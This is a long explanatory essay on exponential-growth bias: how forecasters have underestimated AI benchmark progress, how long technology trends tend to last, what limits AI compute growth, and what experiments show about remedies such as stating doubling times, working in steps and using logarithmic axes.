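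Exponential-growth bias would produce this pattern, but there are other possible causes. The experts may have expected progress to slow down, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure an eight-hour horizon. The medians for the two questions may also come from different people. To find out, LEAP could ask each participant to forecast the horizon at the end of every year until 2030 and explain their reasons. The experts' date already looks late. By November 2026, METR's harder tests showed a 50% horizon of about a working week, although the 80% horizon was much shorter.

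### New methods and old starting points

A new method can make a forecast badly wrong even if the forecaster calculates compound growth correctly. If that caused the errors, forecasts made soon after the breakthrough should be much more accurate than those made before it. People with exponential-growth bias would still forecast too little progress after the breakthrough.

Forecasters had mixed results on MATH. Steinhardt and Metaculus made good forecasts for 2023 after Minerva had appeared. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given only a 5% chance that a model would score above 55% on MATH by 2024. They raised their forecasts after learning about Minerva, but their final forecasts still gave only a 9.3% probability to the score that models reached.

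FrontierMath fits the explanation better. In December 2024, while people were still answering the AI Digest survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards, so people had reacted slightly too strongly to the news.

Outdated starting points also contributed to the errors, most clearly on revenue. Tripling the December figure instead of the August one would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion. That is closer than $16 billion but still more than $11 billion too low, so the faster growth mattered more. On SWE-bench, some respondents started from 55%, the best score before o3, when they should have started from 71.7%, but the median forecast was still too high.

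### Caution and unfamiliarity

Superforecasters do well on most questions by assuming that the world will stay much as it is. This habit could make them underestimate AI whether or not it grows exponentially. But they also expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there was, and the AI Digest respondents expected public concern about technology to rise far more than it did. A general reluctance to predict change would have made those forecasts too low.

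Superforecasters may be cautious only where they know little, but the evidence is mixed. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave the actual results two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. Steinhardt suspects that effort matters too, because experts' casual remarks about benchmarks had seemed worse to him than their later written forecasts. Yet even the experts gave AI only an 8.6% chance of the Olympiad gold it later achieved. By 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

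### Which questions people ask

Forecasters' record also depends on which questions organisers ask. Researchers usually build a benchmark because current models do badly on it, and developers then work to raise their models' scores. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to improve results on SWE-bench. A tournament about new benchmarks will therefore contain many questions on which fast progress is likely, and cautious forecasters will score badly. In the Metaculus tournament, which also asked about supercomputers and research papers, overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

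The record would look different again if it included self-driving cars. Meikle once asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, when they would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median layperson in a small pilot survey said 2055. 2025 has passed, and people still drive nearly all the miles in the United States.

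Forecasters who write their own questions and mark their own answers have even more freedom. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus, a sceptic about language models, counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He may be right about each of them, but his score can't be compared with Cotra's or the superforecasters', because they answered questions somebody else chose.

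## How long do exponential trends in technology last?

The number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially for more than half a century. Processor clock speeds also grew exponentially for about 30 years, but then almost stopped rising. A forecaster who extends a trend past such a stop will overestimate growth, which is the opposite of exponential-growth bias, and can be wrong by just as large a factor. Every exponential trend eventually meets a limit, but forecasters can't tell from this alone whether the limit is two or twenty years away.

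### Why early data can't settle the matter

Suppose an exponential curve and two logistic curves all start at 1 and double, or nearly double, in the first period. The logistic curves have ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

| Period | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |
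| 13 | 8,192 | 99 | 891 |

After three periods, the exponential curve is at 8 and the logistic curve with the lower ceiling is at 7.5, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. After seven periods, they are at 128 and 56. The ceiling is just as hard to estimate from early data. After four periods, the two logistic curves are only 12% apart, although one has a ceiling ten times higher than the other.

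A logistic curve that has reached half its ceiling is only one doubling below the exponential it first followed. If the exponential doubles every four months, the logistic curve is then four months behind, which could simply be due to a late product release. About 13 months later, it is three and a half doublings behind and the gap is obvious.

A higher ceiling delays the slowdown by less than people might expect. A curve with a ceiling of 1,000 reaches its halfway point only 3.3 doublings after an otherwise identical curve with a ceiling of 100, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 13 months. A forecaster who gets the final level wrong by a factor of ten will therefore get the date of the slowdown wrong by only about a year.

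### How well cost trends have predicted later costs

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested trend extrapolation on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of cost data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data before some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

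"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (Nagy et al., 2013) compared six formulas for forecasting the cost of a technology. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of the total number of units ever produced. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

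The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially too. Wright's law gives a cost of Bx^(−w), where x is total production and B and w are constants. If production grows as e^(gt), the cost is Be^(−wgt), which falls exponentially over time. For example, if each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20% and production doubles every two years, both laws predict that the cost will fall by about 11% a year.

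Moore's law, which predicts a technology's cost from time, and Wright's law, which predicts it from cumulative production, disagree only when the growth rate of production changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, so their agreement gives a forecaster little extra confidence.

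A third formula combined both laws. It fitted past costs well but predicted later ones so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Its extra flexibility had let it fit random variation in the data.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast used only six years of data. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by an average amount μ plus a random shock n:

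**y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t**

The shocks accumulate because each year starts where the last one ended. If a forecaster estimates the trend μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/m. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the sum rises from 1.2 after one year to 30 after 10 years and 100 after 20. The typical error in the logarithm grows with the square root of this sum, so it is about nine times as large after 20 years as after one.

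The actual squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version predicts, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. But Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias toward forecasts that were too optimistic or too pessimistic up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted, though few of the technologies had records long enough to test this.

This record probably makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for showing no clear improvement over their whole history. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to drop. One of the 13, nuclear electricity, became two or three times as expensive.

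The technologies in the hindcasts also improved much more slowly than AI. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by about 57% a year. METR's 50% time horizon has grown sevenfold a year since 2023, which is more than twice as steep on a logarithmic scale. Among the hindcast technologies, faster trends were generally more erratic.

### Solar power and the expectation that growth will stop

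Experts could in principle anticipate a change of trend that a formula would miss. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this for six energy technologies by comparing past forecasts with actual costs in 2019. Moore's and Wright's laws gave median forecasts closer to the actual costs than the experts did, and their ranges contained the actual costs more often. Yet every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and markets changed the energy sector in ways that past cost data didn't reflect and the experts didn't anticipate.

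Official projections of solar power were much further off. In its annual outlooks from 2002 to 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, projected that the world would add between 1 and 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50, according to Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017). Unearthed belongs to the campaign group Greenpeace, but the trade publication pv magazine reports similar findings from a journal study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022. The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but its solar projections were far too low.

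The IEA replies that these outlooks are scenarios based on current policies, not forecasts. That defence is weaker for its medium-term market reports, which Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed?* treats as forecasts. The world added a record 153 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2015, and the IEA expected annual additions of 148, 134 and 131 gigawatts over the following three years.

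*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the outlooks went wrong. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay level, which makes total capacity grow in a straight line. The IEA's analysts worked from data rather than guessing, but their projections were linear, like those of people who fail to account for compounding.

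### Clock speeds, aircraft and rockets

Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. That is about 12 doublings in 33 years. At the same pace, processors would have passed 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year reached only about 6 gigahertz.

Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept the heat under control. Then current began to leak through the tiny transistors, so engineers couldn't lower the voltage much further, and this limited clock speeds. Nobody could have found the limit by fitting curves to earlier clock speeds, because the leak didn't show up in them. Someone who understood the physics had a better chance. Transistor counts kept growing, so a forecaster who confused them with clock speeds would have been wrong about one of them.

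A trend can also end for economic reasons. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on S-curves, describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, each taking over as the previous one reached its limits. The last generation reached a maximum of about 3,500 km/h. No country had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record still stands.

Trends can also break by speeding up. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching cargo into orbit has closely followed Wright's law, but that since 2010 each increase in the total launched has cut the cost by more than before. Forecasters who allow for a break should therefore widen their range in both directions, unless they have a specific reason to expect a slowdown.

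### The argument for extending the AI trend

In September 2025, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser argued that commentators were ignoring a steady trend in AI, as many had ignored the early growth of Covid-19. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* makes the same comparison and adds one with solar power. It points out that anything that doubles twice a year, as the length of tasks AI can complete has done, grows a millionfold in ten years.

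The comparison with Covid-19 is a good reason to take a small but doubling quantity seriously, but it does not justify extending the doubling for a decade, because epidemics slow down when people change their behaviour or the virus runs out of people to infect. A million times the 12-hour horizon of early 2026 would be about 6,000 years of full-time work, which no existing test could measure.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* offers a default for people who don't know what drives a trend. They should expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted so far, an idea known as Lindy's law. If a trend is a years old and we have caught it at a random point in its life, the chance that it ends within the next b years is:

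**b / (a + b)**

The essay dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. The trend would then have a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining duration would be seven years.

The answer depends heavily on which trend the forecaster means. Epoch AI's capability index has risen faster since about April 2024, so the faster pace was only two years old when the essay appeared, and Lindy's law gives it a 50% chance of ending within another two years. The law is therefore a reasonable argument against expecting progress to stop at any moment, but it gives much weaker support for the recent growth rate than for growth in general.

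### A premature S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data supported a plateau at least as well as an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

A logistic curve levels off at twice the height of its steepest point. The best model METR had measured by that date, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about two hours, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already reached 5.3 hours in METR's January figures. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and even the low end of its wide uncertainty interval was above four hours. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) says the new models debunked the paper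 "in real time".

The logistic curve's close fit was misleading. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison favoured the logistic. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise the squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. They also measured both errors on the data they had used for fitting, as happened with the over-flexible cost formula. They acknowledge both problems and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

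Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. They prove that a product of many evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing rapidly until the last one starts to flatten, and then levels off. On this view, the exponential trend is a series of breakthroughs that happened to arrive in time to sustain it.

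The growth rate depends heavily on when new methods arrive. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by ten over a year and then stops helping. If the next method arrives immediately, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If researchers need another year to find it, the horizon stays flat for that year and the average doubling time rises to 7.2 months. A smooth past trend shows that methods have arrived often enough so far, but it doesn't guarantee that the next one will arrive in time.

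Ge and colleagues' second model stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens. On METR's harder tests in November, the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. The change in tasks makes this an imperfect check on the model, but a plateau starting in July should have been visible by then, though a later one remains possible.

### Narrow tasks and rising costs

Some critics accept the trend but doubt that much about AI in general can be inferred from it. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* contrasts METR's careful description of its graph with the common reading of it as proof of exponential progress in general ability. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, whose author calls METR's tasks "our task suite", notes that these tasks are well defined and easy to score, unlike most real work. It advises against extending the trend lines much past tasks that take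 a person a month.

*Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) adds that the trend may not carry over to work that requires acting in the physical world or collecting data from it. Progress would also slow down if AI needed lengthy scientific experiments to improve, but there was no sign of this when the essay appeared.

As Nguyen and Fithian point out in their reanalysis of METR's tasks, METR estimates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the exponential trend comes from the results, not the method. But they also found that some tenfold increases in the horizon are much easier than others, so steady growth in hours doesn't necessarily mean steady growth in ability.

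The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that companies can keep making progress at the present cost. In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), he examines reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. He argues that most of the gains come from letting models think for longer, which users have to pay for every time, and that the earlier method of training ever larger models on more text has stalled.

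Toby Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*. He expected more compute to sustain progress until then, and thought METR's time horizons might keep rising partly because companies were spending more on each task. Fast growth in 2026 is therefore not evidence against his prediction. A better test would compare successive models at the same cost per task. If time horizons grew much more slowly at a fixed cost, Ord would be right about where the gains come from, even if the overall trend hadn't slowed yet.

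### Limits on money, chips, power and data

The training compute of the largest language models has been growing about fivefold a year. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, spending on the largest training run has to grow about 3.5-fold a year to sustain that trend. Five years after a $1 billion run, the largest run would cost more than $500 billion. Developers also need the chips and the electricity to run them.

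*Slowdown After 2028* argues that companies can't keep increasing training compute at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then, and that human-written text will run out at around the same time. It predicts that after 2027–2029, training compute will take three to four times as long to double. If compute now grows fivefold a year, it would then grow by 50% to 70% a year.

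Slower growth in compute would not necessarily end exponential growth in the time horizon, because developers also find algorithms that get more out of the same compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the time horizon and compute for 54%. The next table applies those shares to the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for progress since 2023. "Slower" means three to four times slower.

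| Growth in compute | Progress in algorithms | Doubling time of the horizon | Increase over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As since 2023 | As since 2023 | 131 days | 330 times |
| Slower | As since 2023 | 205 to 220 days | 31 to 41 times |
| Slower | Slower | 393 to 524 days | 4 to 7 times |
| Slower | Twice as fast | 119 to 124 days | 450 to 590 times |

If compute growth alone slowed, the horizon would return to roughly its average pace since 2019, a doubling every 196 days. The third row would be a noticeable slowdown, and it is plausible because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. The 46% is a rough estimate and may not stay constant, so the rows are more useful for comparison than as forecasts.

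### Can AI speed up its own development?

The main reply to the argument about limits is that AI could speed up AI research. If AI systems helped researchers improve algorithms twice as fast, the gain would slightly more than cancel the slowdown in compute (last row of the table). *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicts that progress will speed up once AI automates a significant part of AI research, but also that compute will grow more slowly from around 2030.

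The parts of research that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed. By Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes about 3.6 times as fast, and it can never become more than five times as fast, however fast AI does its share. The gain is smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish on a limited supply of chips.

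AI progress has already accelerated once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used in the fitting, which is a much better test than closeness of fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, a new method, so it doesn't show that AI was speeding up research.

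The 2026 evidence on AI-assisted research is mixed. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI, though outsiders can't check the evidence. Across all companies, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady pace since 2024. If AI-assisted research has sped up the whole field, the effect is either still too small to see in the index or has only offset the growing difficulty of finding new gains.

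### What should change a forecaster's mind

Someone who expects the trend to continue needs to know in advance what evidence would count against that forecast. The table lists some examples. A benchmark score that levels off near 100% should not count against it, and neither should the general fact that exponential trends end.

| Observation | Moves the forecast towards | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
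| New models from several companies stay on the trend, at a similar cost per task | Continuation | The tasks may resemble the training data |
| Several leading models in a row fall more than one doubling below the trend | Slowing | Companies may be holding back their best models |
| The horizon at a fixed cost per task grows more slowly | Slowing | Prices may fall enough to compensate |
| Companies cut their orders for chips and power | Slowing, after a delay | Better algorithms may make up for some of the loss |
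| Several companies improve faster, and need less compute for the same result | Acceleration | A new method may be responsible, with a one-time gain |

As of late 2026, the evidence suggested that the exponential trend would continue for another year or so. The time horizon was still growing exponentially on harder tasks, and the most specific prediction of an early plateau had failed. A slowdown is much more plausible from 2028 onwards, because constraints on money, chips and data could cause one at roughly that time. Faster growth than the recent pace is also a serious possibility, but the best evidence for it so far comes from a single company.

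## What reduces the bias, and what does not?

Even a forecaster with good reason to expect an exponential trend to continue can get the result badly wrong by guessing it instead of calculating it. Researchers tested many remedies for this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments were trying to explain how fast cases could grow. Economists tested others on questions about savings and debt. The most successful remedies made the arithmetic easier, while knowing about the bias protected people much less.

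### Doubling times and "how long until"

Schonger and Sele used an epidemic experiment to compare ways of describing the same growth. In March 2020, while Swiss universities were closed, 459 students from fields such as law, medicine and architecture read about a country with 974 cases. Schonger and Sele assigned each student at random to see either the daily growth rate or the doubling time, and to estimate either how many cases there would be in 30 days or how long it would take to reach a million. They asked the students not to use calculators.

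In the table, fast growth is 26% a day, or a doubling every three days, and slow growth is 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days. Correct answers are in brackets. A student who overestimated the time also counts as having underestimated growth.

| Version | Fast growth: median answer | Underestimated | Slow growth: median answer | Underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, number of cases | 15,000 (999,253) | 90% | 5,000 (12,923) | 65% |
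| Doubling time, number of cases | 256,000 (997,376) | 67% | 15,000 (13,105) | 41% |
| Growth rate, time to a million | 30 days (30) | 42% | 90 days (80) | 54% |
| Doubling time, time to a million | 30 days (30) | 21% | 80 days (80) | 28% |

Students underestimated a fast-growing epidemic much less when they knew its doubling time than when they knew its growth rate. The epidemic doubled ten times in 30 days. The median answer from students who knew the rate amounted to about four doublings, which was too low by a factor of 67. The median answer from students who knew the doubling time amounted to about eight doublings, which was too low by a factor of four.

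Doubling times probably help because people can double a number in their heads, while hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times. A student who rounded 974 to 1,000 and doubled it eight times would get exactly the median of 256,000. Some students may have counted doublings and stopped too early, although a single median can't prove it.

Schonger and Sele recommend that people who are given a growth rate convert it to a doubling time with the rule of 72. But the rule slightly underestimates doubling times when growth is fast. At 26% a day, that small error produces a forecast of nearly 1.8 million cases after 30 days, when the correct figure is one million. The exact formula is safer for fast growth.

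Asking about time produced even better answers when growth was fast. At the first day's increase of 253 cases a day, reaching a million would take almost 11 years, but the students' median answer was 30 days. When growth was slow and the rate was stated, asking about time helped much less, and the improvement over asking about cases could have been chance.

The same mistake also produces a smaller error in estimates of time than in estimates of cases. If cases double every three days and reach a million in 30 days, someone who believes they double every six days will estimate that reaching a million takes 60 days, which is wrong by a factor of two. Asked for the number of cases after 30 days, the same person will say about 31,000, which is wrong by a factor of 32.

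That difference can't explain why fewer students erred in the direction of the bias. If people relied on one mental curve that was too flat, they should underestimate the number of cases and also overestimate the time growth takes. But the share who underestimated fast growth fell from 90% to 42% when the question changed, so people don't seem to rely on a single curve. They may find it easier to judge how long growth takes than how far it goes.

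Students still had difficulty comparing two growth rates. Slowing the epidemic would avoid about 985,000 cases, but the median estimate was 8,600 among students given growth rates and only 82,000 among those given doubling times. When students were asked how much time the country would gain, the median answer was 60 days with growth rates and 50 days, the correct answer, with doubling times.

Forecasting both scenarios before comparing them made students more consistent. When growth was given as a rate, their estimates of the difference between the scenarios were 69% of the difference between their own two forecasts, instead of 37%. When it was given as a doubling time, they were 81% instead of 14%. This brings the comparison closer to the forecasts, but it doesn't correct the forecasts themselves.

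### Intermediate steps and warnings

Asking for the answer in stages also makes the arithmetic easier. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast gave Americans recruited online the current number of cases, told them it was doubling every three days, and asked them to predict the number 15 days later. One group first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher than the other group's.

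Going step by step had made no difference in Wagenaar and Timmers's experiments, where people had to work out the growth rate themselves. Here people knew the doubling time, and each step required a single doubling. Intermediate steps therefore seem to help people compound a rate they already know, but not to discover the rate.

*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) repeated this experiment with 124 political science students in Germany in November 2020. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, then estimated the number for 9 April. The treated group could write down four intermediate figures, and its mean estimate was 142% higher than the control group's.

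The German experiment is weaker evidence for the effect of the steps themselves, because the treated students were also told to double the number every three days, while the control group had to infer that from the two counts. Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalysed the American data and suspect that 10% to 15% of those participants answered carelessly, since many gave unrealistically high figures at the first step. Both experiments found a large increase, but its exact size is uncertain.

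There is less evidence that warnings help. In another experiment, Lammers and colleagues told some participants that many people forget how the spread of the virus speeds up, and that cases in the United States were doubling every three days. These participants then estimated the previous week's growth more accurately than a control group, although they still underestimated it. The improvement may have come from the doubling time alone rather than the warning.

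Most of the Swiss students were aware of the bias. When Schonger and Sele asked how others had answered the question about fast growth, 83% of the students given growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times thought most answers had been too low. Yet 90% of the first group and 67% of the second gave answers that were too low themselves. People who know about the bias can still correct for it by far too little, or assume that it mainly affects others.

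### Logarithmic scales

Ciccione and colleagues found that a logarithmic axis reduced the bias, but other researchers found that it made people's answers worse. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks they set.

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) asked 95 students in Vilnius the same questions about a graph of invented daily COVID-19 cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. About half the students studied foreign languages and half studied computer science. Each student saw the graph with either an ordinary or a logarithmic axis.

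| Task | Correct, ordinary axis | Correct, logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| Read off the cases in Spain on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or Finland's | 60% | 96% |

The logarithmic axis made the graph harder to read but the trend easier to recognise. Students could judge whether the Czech outbreak resembled Spain's or Finland's by comparing slopes, without reading the numbers on the axis. On the ordinary axis, the Czech outbreak had started later than Spain's, so it looked like Finland's small one.

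In the first task, the point was halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000. On a logarithmic axis, that point represents the square root of 100 × 1,000, or about 316, but many students answered 500 instead of 300. Reading a logarithmic axis as if it were linear always makes a value between two marks too high. A point a third of the way from 100 to 1,000 represents about 215, but would be 400 on a linear reading.

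This mistake can also affect forecasts. When students predicted the number of Czech cases on day 10, their answers were too low on the ordinary axis and too high on the logarithmic one. They may have extended the line correctly and then misread the value at its end.

A 2020 experiment by Romano and colleagues seems to contradict the others. As Melnik-Leroy and colleagues describe it, people who saw a logarithmic graph had much more trouble describing it and making predictions, and tended to overestimate. Misreading the axis could explain the difference, because people need to read it to predict a number but not to choose the right trajectory. Experience with graphs may not prevent such misreading, since another study found that professional ecologists also read ordinary axes more accurately than logarithmic ones.

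People made better numerical forecasts when researchers first explained logarithmic scales to them. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues briefed 122 volunteers on these scales, then showed them the first 20 days of several imaginary epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. Each epidemic appeared on both a linear and a logarithmic axis. The axis ended either at 1,000, which suited the data, or at 10,000, as it might if the graph also included a country with a larger outbreak.

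When cases grew by an average of 31% a day, forecasts from the logarithmic graphs were close to correct, while those from the ordinary graphs were too low. At 34%, the logarithmic graphs still led to better forecasts. Between 36% and 38%, people underestimated growth on every graph, and the logarithmic graphs mostly led to better forecasts only when compared with the ordinary graph whose axis ended at 10,000. That axis squeezes the first 20 days into the bottom tenth of the graph, where even fast growth looks flat. The choice of range made no difference on the logarithmic axis.

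The growth of these epidemics slowed a little every day, as COVID-19's had. Hutzler and colleagues point out that this made the task easier, because people usually expect too little growth. Part of the accuracy at 31% may therefore come from the slowdown matching people's bias, and the same people might have underestimated an epidemic with a constant doubling time.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also tested whether a two-slide lesson could fix the problems with each axis. For the logarithmic axis, the lesson explained that each main label was ten times the one before and added labels between them. Correct readings of the Spanish point rose from 35% to 89% among the computer science students, but only from 50% to 58% among the language students, which could be chance. The two groups had done about equally well before the lesson, so a mathematical education seems to have helped students learn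 from the lesson but not read the axis correctly without it.

The slides' lesson for the ordinary axis was to compare the size and timing of the outbreaks. After the lesson, the share of students choosing the right trajectory rose from about 61% to 93%. Average forecasts for day 10 also moved closer to the correct figure of 640 cases, rising from 282 to 406 among language students and from 414 to 615 among computer science students. Some of the improvement may come from taking a second look, because the students answered the same questions about the same data twice, minutes apart, and no comparison group tried again without a lesson.

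### Numbers instead of graphs

Showing people a list of numbers instead of a graph may also help. For *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) recruited 334 people from 43 countries online in March 2020. Participants saw three weekly counts of real COVID-19 cases from unnamed countries, either as a graph or as numbers only, and earned extra money for accurate predictions of the next two weeks.

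In an online experiment, the median participant missed 42% of the growth in the first week after the data ended, measured on a logarithmic scale. People who saw numbers underestimated growth significantly less than people who saw a graph. A likely reason is that dividing each value by the one before it is easier with numbers than with points on a graph. But this is a single experiment, and in a 1975 study people underestimated the growth of a pollution index even when they saw it as numbers.

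Living through an epidemic didn't help either. For the same week, the median error was 30% among people in countries with fewer than 100 cases and 57% in countries with 1,000 or more. Banerjee and colleagues found this puzzling and suggested people in badly affected countries may have hoped the end was near. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that experience makes the bias worse.

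### Calculators, spreadsheets and formulas

A calculator compounds correctly if its user knows what to enter. Cordes and colleagues tested this with 76 business students at a German university, who had studied compound interest extensively in their first year. The students answered 14 questions about household finance without help, then the same questions with a pocket calculator. The share of answers within 10% of the correct one rose from 8% to 75%.

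The improvement depended on the question. With a calculator, 89% of answers were accurate for the future value of a single investment, but only 10% were accurate for savings plans with a deposit every year. Each deposit earns interest for a different length of time, so a student who doesn't know the formula has to compound every deposit separately and add up the results.

No control group answered twice without a calculator, so some of the gain could be due to practice. But the students never learned the right answers between the two rounds, and practice alone is unlikely to have produced such a large gain.

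Having a spreadsheet did not noticeably help students in California answer questions about exponential growth. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2016) asked 32 questions about growing and shrinking assets, offering up to $25 for an accurate answer and nothing for one that was wrong by half or more. The 48 students without any tools would have earned $11.33 on average, and the 36 with a spreadsheet $11.47. Because the groups were small, the true effect could be about $2 above or below this 14-cent difference, but a large benefit is unlikely.

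The German students had more relevant training, and many of their questions needed only one standard formula. Some of the Californian questions involved regular deposits or interest rates that changed every period, and the Californian students used a custom spreadsheet program that they had not tried beforehand. Any of these differences could explain why one tool helped and the other did not. Both experiments suggest that a tool is of little use to someone who can't set up the problem.

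In an experiment by Foltice and Langer from 2017, cited by Cordes and colleagues, a calculator increased people's errors on certain tasks because they trusted a flawed formula over common sense. The evidence on teaching is mixed. Schonger and Sele report that lessons on exponential growth reduced the bias somewhat in two studies, including a field experiment on pension contributions in China, and had almost no effect in two others.

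### Overconfidence and the demand for help

People could look up the answer or ask someone if they knew how badly they judged exponential growth, but most don't know. The German business students thought that 37% of their unaided answers were within 10% of the correct one, when only 8% were.

Levy and Tasoff measured overconfidence by asking students how much they would pay for the correct answer. On average, students earned $11.33 without the answer and were guaranteed $25 with it, so it was worth at least $13.67 to them, but they offered only $5.70. By this measure, 86% of the students were overconfident. The most biased students tended to be the most overconfident, so the people who most need help may be the least likely to look for it.

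The same students offered too much for the spreadsheet. Those who later received it for free had been willing to pay $4.59, although it did not measurably change their earnings. On nearly half of the questions, students in the control group valued the spreadsheet as highly as the correct answer, so they must have expected to use it almost perfectly.

The German students also misjudged when a calculator would be useful. On the easiest questions, they offered €8.27 for it, and it raised their earnings by €8.23. On the savings plans, they offered €8.65, but it raised their earnings by €1.62. Across all questions, an extra euro of benefit raised their offers by only eight cents. Their offers depended much more on how unsure they felt about their first answer.

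Levy and Tasoff argue that overconfidence explains why people buy too little financial advice. The calculator experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because those students were eager for help once they had to consider each question and rate their confidence. Outside a laboratory, people rarely have to rate their confidence, and they may not realize that they are guessing about compound growth.

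### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the quality of the evidence, not by the size of the effect. For each of the first six, at least one randomised experiment varied only that remedy. The evidence on the last three is mixed or harder to interpret.

| Remedy | Result | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the doubling time instead of the growth rate | Fewer people underestimated in every comparison | One experiment, with students |
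| Ask how long growth will take | Correct median for fast growth | Little help for slow growth with a stated rate |
| Work in steps of one doubling | Final estimates 2.4 to 2.7 times higher | One of two experiments also told people to double |
| Use a logarithmic axis | Better recognition of trends, worse reading of values | Results depend on the task and the explanation |
| Show numbers instead of a graph | Less underestimation | One online experiment |
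| Provide a spreadsheet without training | No measurable gain | Small groups and unfamiliar software |
| Use a calculator and a known formula | Accurate answers rose from 8% to 75% | No control group, and failure on savings plans |
| Give a short lesson | Large gains in some studies, almost none in others | Tests often followed within minutes |
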